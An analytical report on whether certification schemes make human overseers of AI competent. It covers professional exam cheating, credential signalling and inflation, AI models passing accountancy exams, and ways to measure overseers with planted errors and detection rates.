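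In a similar case, the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, fined KPMG Netherlands $25 million on 10 April 2024 because more than 500 staff had cheated on mandatory internal tests between October 2017 and December 2022. Ho (2024), in *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating*, reports that the staff, including some partners, sent each other answers or took tests together. The regulator fined the former head of assurance, who had taken part, $150,000 and permanently barred him from auditing companies listed in the United States. The firm and the executive neither admitted nor denied the findings.

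KPMG Netherlands had known since June 2020 that staff in India who supported its audits had cheated, but it did almost nothing to investigate its own people until a whistleblower came forward in July 2022. Its completion records had shown no sign of cheating, because a record looks the same whether or not someone used a colleague's answers.

In the most recent case, a partner and registered company auditor at KPMG Australia took an internal AI course in July 2025. The course told staff to download a reference manual, and the partner uploaded it to an AI tool to answer an exam question. The firm's software detected the upload in August. Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (February 2026) reported a fine of 10,000 Australian dollars and 27 other cases since July in which staff had used AI to cheat on internal tests. The partner also had to retake the test,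 according to City AM's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training*.

Passing a test by asking an AI tool to search a manual is little evidence of whether someone can judge a case without AI, as an overseer must. But many AI courses teach this kind of search, so the firm might reasonably have allowed the partner to use it in a test of how well people use AI.

These cases show that completion records can be false on a large scale for years, even at firms with strong professional and commercial reasons to keep them accurate. They can't show how common cheating is, because regulators and firms relied on tips and detection software, which will have missed some cheats. Most staff may well have taken their tests honestly. KPMG Australia found cases as soon as it began to monitor tests for AI use in 2024, so a firm that reports no cheating may not have checked for it.

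The cases also don't show whether the people who cheated were worse auditors. Tax Notes (2022) quotes the SEC's concern about auditors who "needed to cheat in order to meet" minimum requirements. Some probably did need to, but others may have been competent auditors who knew the material and wanted to save an hour.

### When everyone follows the rule and it still doesn't help

A certification scheme could be of little use even if nobody cheated. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In the familiar kind, staff don't follow their organisation's policy. In the other, which they consider more common and more consequential, staff follow the policy but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. They call this a gap between means and ends.

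The annual phishing training at UC San Diego Health comes close to serving mainly as proof of compliance. The hospital system delivered the course, so an auditor who checked only whether it took place would have found nothing wrong. But employees who had taken it recently did no better at avoiding phishing than those who had taken it long before.

According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that try to monitor work whose effects are unclear tend to develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly, and divert resources from their main goals. A housing office could follow this pattern by adding a new level of certificate after every embarrassing mistake. If its 20 officers each spend 20 hours a year on courses, that takes 400 hours, enough to give 4,000 drafts a second look at six minutes each. The courses might still be worth it, but the office can't know unless it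 compares how each option affects the number of wrong decisions.

Closing the first gap can widen the second. Suppose a regulator worries that employers only pretend to train people, and so requires the same 20-hour course and exam everywhere. Inspectors could easily enforce this rule. But staff in a housing office and a hospital need to watch for different errors, and the standard course takes up time they could use to practise on their own systems' mistakes. The amended Article 4 of the AI Act avoids this problem by leaving employers free to choose their measures, but it also makes a weak programme harder to challenge.

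*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) discusses the same problem in corporate social responsibility and calls on researchers to study how companies' programmes affect the environment and society, not only whether companies carry them out. In AI oversight, the equivalent would be to follow the applicants and count how many still receive a wrong decision.

A certification scheme can end up useless without anyone planning it. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical outside pressure developed gaps between policy and practice in different ways. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A housing office could easily create such a gap by accident if the personnel department buys a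 course, the IT department installs an update that makes part of it obsolete, and a team leader who has heard of neither raises the daily quota.

### What happened at certified companies

The best evidence on whether certificates change practice comes from management standards, where auditors certify whole organisations instead of individuals. ISO 14001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its environmental impact, and ISO 9001 does the same for the quality of its products and services. Both mostly concern procedures, so a certified factory may still pollute more than an uncertified one.

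Aravind and Christmann (2011) found no significant overall difference in environmental performance between facilities with and without ISO 14001 certification. But the certified facilities varied widely in how carefully they implemented the standard. Those that implemented it well performed better than uncertified facilities, while those that implemented it poorly performed about the same as uncertified ones.

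An outsider who saw only the certificate could not have told the two groups apart. The result also suggests that the standard's requirements can work when people follow them. But facilities with capable managers may be better at both implementing a standard and reducing pollution, in which case the standard would explain only part of the difference between the groups.

ISO 9001 has a more encouraging record. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, followed nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at those that had adopted the standard. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

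These benefits suggest that certification is more than an empty ritual, but they don't prove that the work itself improved. If customers prefer certified suppliers, the certificate alone can win a company more orders, raising its sales and payroll even if its products stay the same. Companies that expect to grow may also be more likely to seek certification, and matching can't fully correct for this. Injuries are a more direct measure of what happens on the shop floor, and the improvement in them was small.

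There is now also a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which Interface describes as a useful precedent for recording staff competence. Judging by Aravind and Christmann's results, a client should treat a certificate for this standard as a reason to ask how the employer applies it, and still want to see what the employer's overseers catch.

### What documented duties can achieve

Defenders of formal schemes can accept much of this and still want the paperwork. Until an office writes down who oversees its AI system, everyone may check it only when they have time. Once a named person has the duty in writing, their manager can ask for hours and money to do the job, and will find it harder to reassign those hours.

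The duty also gives the officer grounds to refuse a rushed deadline. If her team leader wants 60 drafts cleared by the evening, she can reply that the office's rules require her to check each one against the file. Without such a rule, she has only her opinion that the pace is too fast. An applicant's lawyer can use the same rule to ask why she spent only two minutes on an application she refused.

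Even widely ignored rules can be useful later. EY's auditors broke exam rules for years, but the SEC could take enforcement action because those rules existed and the firm had a duty to maintain proper quality control. KPMG Australia now plans to publish cases of AI-related cheating in its annual results. This may pressure its competitors to do the same, in which case an internal rule would have led to a form of outside scrutiny.

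Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling is harmful overall. They suggested that people who publicly commit to a procedure may act in good faith and make the organisation more effective in the long run. They also warned that inspection can lower morale, because it implies that colleagues might not be doing their jobs properly. An office that constantly tests its officers could lose some of the goodwill that makes them careful.

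Two papers on Edelman's book *Working Law* make related points. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) accepts that companies' own versions of compliance can explain why civil rights laws may do little to reduce inequality, but argues that these versions are not always harmful. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks under what conditions symbolic structures might become effective.

To be more than proof of compliance, a document that assigns someone to oversee AI probably has to let her invoke that duty against her own employer. If she has the title but no time to review drafts and no power to reject them, the document may make things worse, because her employer can blame her for errors she had no real chance to catch. The case for documentation is therefore strongest where the same document limits her workload and specifies what happens when she stops the system.

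### Telling a working scheme from a paper one

An inspector who can't spend 250 hours deciding applications again can still look for signs that the scheme affects how the office works.

| What to look at | Working scheme | Paper scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Failed assessments | Some officers fail, and stop approving drafts until they pass | Everyone passes, or those who fail carry on as before |
| Workload | Officers have protected time for checking | Quotas stayed the same when the scheme began |
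| Rejected drafts | Managers pass on recurring faults to the developer | Officers must justify rejections but never approvals |
| Course content | It changes when the system starts making new errors | It stays the same after every update |
| Missed errors | The office looks for them and tells the officers | The office hears of them only through appeals |
| Test security | The office checks for shared answers | The office assumes that every pass is honest |

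No single sign is conclusive. An office with well-chosen officers might have no failures for a year, and one with a very good AI system might reject few drafts. Some signs are also easy to fake once staff know that inspectors count them. If an inspector expects to see rejected drafts, a manager can tell officers to reject a few harmless ones each week.

Evidence that the employer accepted delays or expense because of the scheme is harder to fake. An inspector could ask for the last time an officer delayed the queue or stopped the system because of doubts, then ask that officer what happened next. She could also ask to see the worst result the scheme has produced and what the office spent in response. An office with a working scheme should be able to answer both questions after a year or two, unless its AI system has made almost no mistakes. If the manager can offer only a completion rate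 of 100%, the inspector has good reason to sample the drafts after all.

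## Do AI credentials lose value as more people hold them?

A credential becomes less useful for ranking people as more of them earn it, but that alone does not make oversight worse. Oversight gets worse when people can earn the credential with less competence. AI tools can now make this happen even if the exam and its pass mark stay the same, because they can answer most professional exam questions for the candidate.

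### How a certificate can inform an employer without teaching anything

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why employers might pay people more for holding a credential even if earning it teaches them nothing. Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is. But if able people find the credential easier to earn, less able people may decide it isn't worth the trouble, and employers can then infer something about an applicant's ability from whether they hold it.

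Suppose the housing office pays an extra €5,000 a year to officers with an AI certificate, which they must renew every year. The effort this takes is equivalent to losing €3,000 for able officers and €7,000 for less able officers. Able officers therefore gain €2,000 by getting the certificate, while the others would lose €2,000. Only able officers get it, so the office can identify them, even though the course has improved nobody's work.

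Suppose an easier exam, or help from a chatbot, cuts the less able officers' cost to €4,000. They now gain €1,000 by taking the certificate, so everyone takes it and the office can't use it to identify the able officers. The office could reduce the bonus to €3,500, which would again attract only the able. But if the chatbot does all the work, the cost is the same for both groups and no bonus would attract only the able. Making the certificate more tedious for everyone wouldn't help, because it identifies able officers only if their cost is lower than the others'.

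The office might instead move the €5,000 bonus to the next tier, a silver certificate that officers can take only after the first one. Suppose silver costs able officers another €1,500 and less able officers another €3,000. The two certificates together would then cost €4,500 and €7,000, so once again only able officers would take them. The office could tell the two groups apart, as it could at the start, but able officers would keep only €500 of the bonus instead of €2,000. If chatbots make the silver certificate easy too, the office may require a gold one.

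Economists comparing people with similar exam scores have found that a credential sometimes raises pay even without a difference in skill. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000) compared young dropouts with the same low scores on the GED, a substitute for a high school diploma, across American states with different pass marks. White dropouts who received the credential earned 10% to 19% more than those who didn't, but there was no clear effect for minority dropouts. Clark and Martorell (2014) compared students who narrowly passed and narrowly failed their high school exit exams, and found little sign that the diploma itself raised earnings.

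### Three meanings of credential inflation

More people may earn a certificate while its standard stays the same. Suppose housing aid officers must reject eight out of ten wrong AI drafts without rejecting many right ones, and better training raises the number who can do this from 20 in 100 to 90. The certificate is now almost useless for picking out the best officers, but people applying for housing aid are much better off.

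The standard may also fall while the title stays the same. Of the changes people call inflation, this one does the most direct harm to oversight. If the office starts certifying officers who reject only five out of ten wrong drafts, an officer at the new minimum will approve 25 of every 50 wrong drafts instead of 10. Managers who still trust the title may make things worse by dropping other checks.

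Finally, employers may raise their requirements for work that hasn't changed, for instance by demanding a gold certificate for reviews that silver holders already do well. This doesn't lower anyone's detection rate, but it takes time away from checking drafts and can exclude good officers who can't afford another exam.

*The Credential Society* (1979), the sociologist Randall Collins's classic work on rising requirements, argues that American employers asked for more education mainly because more people had it, and much less because jobs had become technically harder. Once most applicants have finished high school, a diploma no longer sets anyone apart, so people who want an advantage go to college and employers begin to ask for degrees. Collins compared this to inflation, in which money buys less as the supply of it grows.

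He cited an estimate that only about 15% of the rise in American workers' education during the twentieth century came from a shift towards more skilled occupations, while the other 85% happened within the same job categories. That fits his theory but doesn't prove it, since the work within a category can also become harder.

More recent studies have used job advertisements. *Dismissed by Degrees* (Fuller and Raman, 2017) found that 67% of American advertisements for production supervisors asked for a college degree, although only 16% of the people doing that job had one. *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) came closer to isolating the cause. It found that employers raised their requirements in the places and occupations where soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan looked for civilian work. The soldiers' return had not changed the work, so employers were probably asking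 for more because they had more applicants to choose from.

Requirements for AI skills are also rising quickly. *Are AI Certifications Worth It?* (2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, cites a survey in which more than a third of entry-level job openings required AI skills, nearly three times the share six months earlier. But 60% of employers in the survey already gave interns projects that involved AI, so the work in many of these jobs has changed and the requirement may be reasonable.

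### The growth of AI certificates

Revelio searched the certificates that workers list on online profiles for titles related to AI. Between 2018 and 2023, AI certificates made up 1% to 2% of all professional certificates. The share had tripled by 2024 and reached almost 30% by 2026.

The content of AI certificates changed at the same time. Before ChatGPT's release, machine learning courses accounted for about 90% of them. They now account for less than 5%, and most of the rest cover generative AI or introductory material. LinkedIn Learning issued more than 45% of the generative AI and introductory certificates that workers obtained between 2023 and 2025. Its courses are generally included in a paid LinkedIn subscription, and many employers offer them for free. Many of these credentials probably show only that someone finished a course.

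Machine learning courses may have kept about the same share of all certificates. They made up 90% of AI certificates when AI was 1% to 2% of the total, and 5% when AI was 30%, which is roughly 1% to 2% of all certificates in both cases. Providers also added a huge number of easier AI courses, so the phrase "AI certified" can come to mean less even if no individual course has lowered its standard. An employer who asks for "an AI certificate" without naming one will mostly attract people who have taken an introductory course.

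The 30% figure also makes AI credentials sound more common than they are, because it is a share of certificates, not workers. Revelio found the highest rates among solutions architects and AI professionals, but just over 1% of people in those jobs had an AI certificate, and almost no nurses did. Having one still sets a worker apart from most colleagues, though it may show interest in AI more than skill with it.

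### Do holders earn more because of what they learned?

Workers with AI certificates do better when they change jobs. Revelio compared them with workers in the same state who had no such certificate but had similar roles, seniority, tenure, pay and exposure to AI. Among those who moved between 2023 and 2025, 38.9% of certificate holders got a more senior role, compared with 33.9% of the others. Certificate holders' pay rose by 23.4% on average, compared with 18.2% for the others. Learning News' *Are AI certifications worth it?* gives lower figures for these pay rises from the same analysis, 18.1% and 15.3%, so the exact size of the pay gap is uncertain.

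Much of this gap could reflect who enrols. Certificate holders earned about $8,000 more than other people in the same occupation and at the same seniority, and Revelio warns that its matching did not fully remove this difference. It also could not match people on ambition. Someone who has already decided to look for a better job may take a course to improve her profile, in which case her plan to move led to the certificate. Revelio rightly treats its results as correlations.

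The premium was smaller in occupations that are more exposed to AI. Revelio suggests that workers there seek certificates to protect themselves, whereas those in less exposed jobs are getting ahead of their colleagues. If so, the same certificate attracts different kinds of people in different occupations, and an employer can't draw the same conclusion from it in every occupation.

Brookings' *The credential boom is here, but which ones actually help workers?* (2026) examines all kinds of non-degree credentials on 156.5 million American resumes. A worker's first job-relevant credential was associated with 3.8% higher pay, and each additional relevant one with another 1.0%. A first irrelevant credential was associated with 1.8% higher pay, and additional irrelevant ones with no further increase.

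Additional certifications, which usually require a supervised exam and renewal, continued to be associated with higher pay if they were relevant. Badges and course certificates mostly brought a single pay increase, whether or not they were relevant, and Brookings concludes that their returns "look more like signaling than skill accumulation".

That reading is plausible, but pay data can't show whether it is right. In Spence's model, a second, harder certificate also raises pay, because it further distinguishes more able workers from less able ones. Brookings used Revelio's data, so the two analyses aren't independent evidence. Neither measured job performance, and a housing officer could earn more after a course while approving just as many wrong drafts.

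### OpenAI's target of 10 million

OpenAI's plan to certify 10 million Americans by 2030 would make its credential far more common than any AI certificate is now. Progress is hard to measure because the company issues several kinds of credential. OpenAI (2025) launched its first certification courses, including AI Foundations, in December 2025 through pilots with employers such as Walmart and John Deere. Its certification app is still invitation-only and limited to businesses and educational institutions, according to the app's help page.

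OpenAI also reports larger numbers, but they don't count certified people. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) says that more than 4 million people had engaged with material from the company's free learning site by September, but doesn't say how many were certified. Haranas reported in November that firms that sell and install OpenAI's products were about to pass 300,000 badges (*OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges*, 2026). Staff at these firms can earn about 15 different badges, so probably far fewer than 300,000 people hold them. Certification is still by invitation, so 10 million certifications are probably a long way off.

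OpenAI has used the name "AI Foundations" for two different credentials. In its December announcement, OpenAI promised people who completed AI Foundations a certification that they had "job-ready AI skills". The free site now offers a course of the same name, which takes 60 to 75 minutes and leads to a badge. OpenAI says on its help page for these courses that the badges "are not certifications". An employer who sees "AI Foundations" on a resume would have to check which credential the applicant holds.

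To earn a badge, learners must score at least 80% on 10 to 20 questions, which the software draws from a bank of 50. Those who fail can try again with a new selection. Suppose a learner knows the answers to 35 of the 50 questions and gets the rest wrong. On a ten-question test, she has about a 36% chance of passing. Over three attempts, her chance of passing at least once is about 74%, even if she learns nothing in between. This is fine for a test meant to help people check their own understanding, but a badge doesn't prove to an employer that its holder knows 80% of the material.

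### AI systems can pass the exams

In Spence's model, an employer can restore a weak signal by requiring a higher tier. This works only if the higher tier is still hard for people who cheat with AI. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, which investment professionals take at three increasingly difficult levels, suggest it may not be.

In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 980 questions from mock exams. The model behind the original ChatGPT failed all three levels, while six newer models passed them all. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 97.6% of the Level I questions correctly and scored 92.0% on the written answers at Level III, although another AI model marked those. The top models did worst on ethics, where they got roughly a fifth of the Level II questions wrong.

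Models did just as well on real exams from 2026. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 models on six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. The exams all took place after the models' reported training cutoffs, so the models were less likely to have seen the questions. Without tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.6%. Both did worst on the tax accountants' exam, where the best score was 79.4%.

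Cheating with AI doesn't require an expensive model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.8% at about 2.5 cents per question. When Sugiura and colleagues let the models search the web and run calculations, all 12 improved, and the weakest rose from 50.9% to 75.8%.

Some exams are still harder for AI models than others. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested 60 models on 30 exams for software testers. Two of the models scored at least 65% on every exam, but small changes to the questions made models less accurate. Rewording old questions might therefore make cheating slightly harder, though stronger models have come out since. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), a fairly small model that runs on a single workstation scored only about 52% before the researchers adapted it. They point out that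 much less has been published about running reactors than about law or medicine. An exam on the errors of one housing office's own AI system would be harder for a chatbot for the same reason, at least until someone gave it the office's manual.

These results don't make a person's unaided pass less informative. A housing officer who knows the rules on self-employment income can use that knowledge to check a draft, whether or not a chatbot can also answer questions about them. The difficulty is establishing that she passed without help. Sugiura and colleagues also caution that a high score doesn't mean a model can replace a licensed accountant, since the job involves more than the exam tests.

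People can use AI to cheat even in exams they sit in person. In November, the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam admitted using a miniature camera and a smartphone to get answers from AI in both stages. Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026) reports that the government is now investigating 528 categories of national qualification. We can't tell from one confession how common such cheating is.

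### How certifying bodies have responded

Some bodies have moved exams out of candidates' homes. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has held its main exams in test centres since March 2026, except in countries where it has none. ACCA cites only security concerns "as technology evolves", but Semafor's *Accountancy exams go in-person as AI cheating soars* (2025) links the decision to AI. One student described candidates photographing questions and asking an AI system for the answers. The change inconveniences some honest candidates, but by Spence's reasoning it is still worthwhile if it makes passing harder for people who don't know the material by more than it does for those who do.

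Test centres also have to keep up with cheating technology. The American exam companies Prometric and Pearson VUE screen candidates for metal and inspect their glasses. *From metal detectors to eyeglass checks, US exams confront AI cheating* (Han, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether such checks can reliably detect glasses with built-in AI.

LinkedIn uses a record of work instead of an exam. In the scheme Fortune (2026) describes, software companies such as Replit and Descript use AI to assess how a person uses their products, then issue a certificate for the person's LinkedIn profile. Months of real use are harder to fake than one test. But a software company has an interest in certifying its own customers, and using a tool skilfully is a different ability from noticing when its output is wrong.

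Writing new questions more often would make it harder to pass with leaked answers, and AI could in principle make the questions cheaper to write. According to ANSI, some certifying bodies have tried writing questions with AI, with mixed results. Some of them stopped and now use AI to find ideas and research for human experts.

### Can a credential that everyone holds still be useful?

Supporters of mass training can reply that a credential doesn't have to rank anyone. When OpenAI (2026) introduced three workplace courses in June, it described their certificates as a simple way to "recognize participation" and to help staff find colleagues building similar workflows. The courses teach people to review AI output, among other things. A short lesson that stops some officers from copying a chatbot's answer straight into a letter does some good even if all their colleagues took it too. The midwifery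 laws helped by raising a very low minimum standard, and they would have helped just as much if every midwife had met it.

The standard for a credential does not have to fall as more people earn it. OpenAI raised its requirements as its number of learners grew. In June, people earned its certificates by completing a course, but by September it was issuing badges that required them to pass an assessment as well.

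In many countries most adults have a driving licence, so it hardly helps a haulage firm choose its best driver, but it still shows that the holder once passed a road test. A certificate for AI overseers could likewise give a manager as much information about the thousandth holder as about the first, if it required every holder to reject at least 80% of wrong drafts and no more than 5% of right ones.

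Grades that depend on rank lack this advantage. If an office gives a gold grade to the top tenth of its officers, it will have the same number of gold officers whether they all improve or all get worse. The grade might help the office assign its hardest files, but it wouldn't show whether any of the officers were good enough.

Keeping a standard fixed takes effort. Questions leak, AI systems start to make different errors, and a certifying body with a public target of certifying 10 million people has a reason to pass people generously, as some sellers of Six Sigma belts do. OpenAI has enlisted ETS, a large American testing organisation, to help keep its assessments sound. A housing office could more simply include a few secret cases from earlier exams in each new exam, taken under supervision and without AI help. If the officers who pass this year do much worse on those cases than those who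 passed two years ago, the standard has probably slipped.

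## What would show that an overseer is competent, and that the scheme made them so?

A competent overseer rejects most wrong outputs, lets most right ones through, and stops the harm when she finds an error. An employer can measure this fairly easily by planting known errors in the outputs she reviews. Showing that a certification scheme made her competent is harder, because it requires a comparison with similar staff who didn't go through the scheme. Nobody appears to have made that comparison for a tiered AI scheme.

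### Why counting rejections misleads

The number of AI outputs a person rejects doesn't show how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones, although software can easily count rejections and a manager may take a high count as a sign of vigilance. Suppose two housing officers each see 1,000 AI drafts, 50 of them wrong, and each rejects 100. The first rejects 40 wrong drafts and 60 right ones, while the second rejects 10 wrong drafts and 90 right ones.

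| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| False alarm rate | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 90 of 950 (9.5%) |
| d′ | 2.4 | 0.5 |

As before, d′ is z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate). The first officer's is 0.84 − (−1.53), or about 2.4, and the second's is −0.84 − (−1.31), or about 0.5. Someone who rejected drafts at random would have equal detection and false alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0. The second officer is not far above that. She found ten wrong drafts by rejecting 100, and a random 100 would have included about five.

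A manager could learn more by asking a specialist to recheck only the rejected drafts. This would take 100 checks per officer and show that the first officer was right 40 times and the second 10 times. It would also give a good estimate of each officer's false alarm rate, because the number of correct drafts hardly depends on how many errors slipped through. But it would not show the detection rate, because it leaves out the errors an officer missed. If 70 drafts had been wrong instead of 50, the first officer's false alarm rate would be 6.5% instead of 6.3%, but her detection rate would be 57% instead of 80%.

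### Measures from research on reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have faced the same problem. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight reported the "agreement fraction", the share of decisions that match the AI's. Both housing officers would score 90% on this measure. Eight experiments also reported how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, but this doesn't show whether they were right to switch.

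Two newer measures require people to decide each case alone before they see the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right.

The officer in the first housing example could have decided 35 of the 50 wrongly drafted files correctly without help, but caught only 20 of the errors. Her relative self-reliance is therefore 20 out of 35, or 57%, while her detection rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Suppose she would also have got 100 of the 950 correctly drafted files wrong on her own, but decided 90 of them correctly after seeing the draft. Her relative AI reliance is then 90%. Her employer could conclude from these figures that she benefits from good drafts but too often accepts a bad one when she would have decided correctly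 without it.

Neither measure counts the 15 files that she and the AI would both have got wrong, though those applicants also lose their aid. An employer therefore still needs the detection rate. Writing down a first decision takes time and may make people think harder than usual, so it is better to do this for a sample of files than for every file.

Raees and Papangelis add that 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices, mostly crowdworkers, and that most of the measures require a fixed right answer. An employer can use the formulas but shouldn't expect its own staff to get similar scores.

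### How many planted errors are enough?

A planted error is a known mistake that the employer puts among real cases, as airports do with fictional weapons. The number needed depends on how precisely the employer wants to know the detection rate:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

Here p is the expected detection rate, h is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a detection rate of about 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62 planted errors. With only 20, the margin would be about 18 points.

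Using natural errors would take far more work. If 1% of drafts are wrong, the office needs about 6,200 drafts to get 62 errors, and someone has to decide all 6,200 files again to find them. At 15 minutes each, that would take one officer 1,550 hours.

The office should spread the planted errors over the full six months. An officer who reviews 60 drafts a day sees about 7,200 in that time, and 62 planted errors would raise the share of wrong drafts from 1% to about 1.9%. If the office added them all to one week's 300 drafts, the share would rise to 18%. Because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, her score for that week would probably overstate how well she usually catches them.

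### Which errors to plant, and how

Whether someone finds a planted error can depend as much on how hard the error is to find as on the person's skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short programs with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Depending on the task, between 8% and 75% of participants fixed the defect. The researchers had not noticed such large differences in their pilot. An office that tested one officer on easy errors and another on hard ones would learn almost nothing about how skilled either officer was.

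Grading the errors by severity helps show whether an overseer catches only obvious mistakes, which an average score would hide. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on about 180 errors inserted into astrophysics papers and about as many in machine learning papers, ranging from subtle to blatant. Nearly all the systems did better as the errors became more obvious. The best few caught more than half of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed almost all of the blatant ones.

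Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. People may not miss the same errors, but a draft that leaves out an applicant's disability contains no false sentence for an officer to notice. Litvak did not count false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. An employer should count false alarms and make sure its planted errors resemble real ones.

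Planted errors are best based on errors that the office's own AI system has already made. But if the office uses only errors that officers caught, it will test officers on the kind they already catch. It should also use errors found through successful appeals and by having someone decide a random sample of files again without seeing the AI's draft.

An officer should get credit only if she rejects the draft for the right reason. If the draft misstates an applicant's income and she returns it because of a clumsy sentence, she hasn't found the error. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted 36 errors into an AI-written paper and asked reviewers to record where each problem they found was and explain it. A housing office could ask its officers to do the same in one line.

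The office can tell its officers that it plants errors, which is fairer than hiding the practice, but it should not say when or how many, because people check differently when they expect errors. Officers should receive different but equally hard cases so that they can't warn one another.

The timing of feedback also matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group contained six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, an officer who hears that she missed a planted error may catch another a few minutes later because she is temporarily more alert.

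The office can protect applicants by planting errors in copies of closed files instead of in live ones. The copies should have changed names but keep all the supporting documents. The software should block any letter or payment from these copies, and someone outside the officer's team should keep the list and confirm that nothing went out. The copies must otherwise look normal. If real files have telephone notes and the copies don't, officers will soon learn to recognise them.

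Planted cases should arrive at the normal pace and count towards the usual quota. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much the time available can matter, though its reviewer was an AI model. The model checked short financial drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure, by looking up figures in the companies' accounts. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup per draft and all of them with nine. If an officer can open every payslip during an exam but only one in five at her desk, the exam will overstate what she catches at work.

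### Does she act on what she notices?

Finding an error takes several steps, and an overseer can fail at any of them. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, she must have the right information, notice the relevant signs, interpret them correctly and be able to intervene, and a workable intervention must exist. Dissanayake and colleagues traced a similar sequence across 71 tasks in which the AI agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect.

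| Step | Tasks in which participants got this far |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. They nearly always checked something, but often the wrong thing. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

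A written exam that shows candidates the suspicious result and asks what it means would not test the step where most of these participants failed. An exam that asks them to spot the error but not to correct it would not catch failures like the four cases where people recognised the defect but didn't fix it.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Advanced users of the programming language fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, although those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds elsewhere, a certification level based on how much someone uses AI will be of little help in judging whether they can oversee it.

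The housing office should follow each planted error to its outcome. It could use its records to check whether the officer opened the payslip, whether she rejected the draft, what reason she gave, and whether the software would have sent the letter anyway. If she rejected the draft and her team leader overruled her, she was competent but the oversight failed, and retraining her would not help.

Some AI systems act before anyone reads a final output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work. If the housing office used an agent that contacted employers for proof of income, a test could have it address an email about one applicant to another applicant's employer. The officer would pass only if she stopped the email before the agent sent it. The office should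 use a dummy address so that no employer receives the email if she fails to stop it.

Results from planted errors should also be checked against real work, since staff might become good at finding only the planted ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect they discover in AI-generated work, along with its severity, how long it took to find and what kind of human review the work had received. A housing office could do the same for a random sample of approved drafts. If its officers get better at finding planted errors but the sample contains as many serious errors as before, the planted errors are probably unrealistic.

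### Testing when the answer key may be wrong

All of these tests assume that the examiner knows which outputs are wrong, and that assumption is becoming less safe. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics, most of which would take a specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but the experts then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors in them.

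An overseer who shared the experts' mistakes would have rejected right answers and received credit for it under the original key. Suppose an exam contains 50 wrong outputs and ten right ones that are marked as errors in the key. The first housing officer, who rejects 80% of wrong outputs and about 6% of right ones, would reject about 41 of these 60 and appear to have a detection rate of 68%. A colleague who was equally good at finding real errors but shared all ten of the examiner's mistakes would reject 50 and appear to have a rate of 83%.

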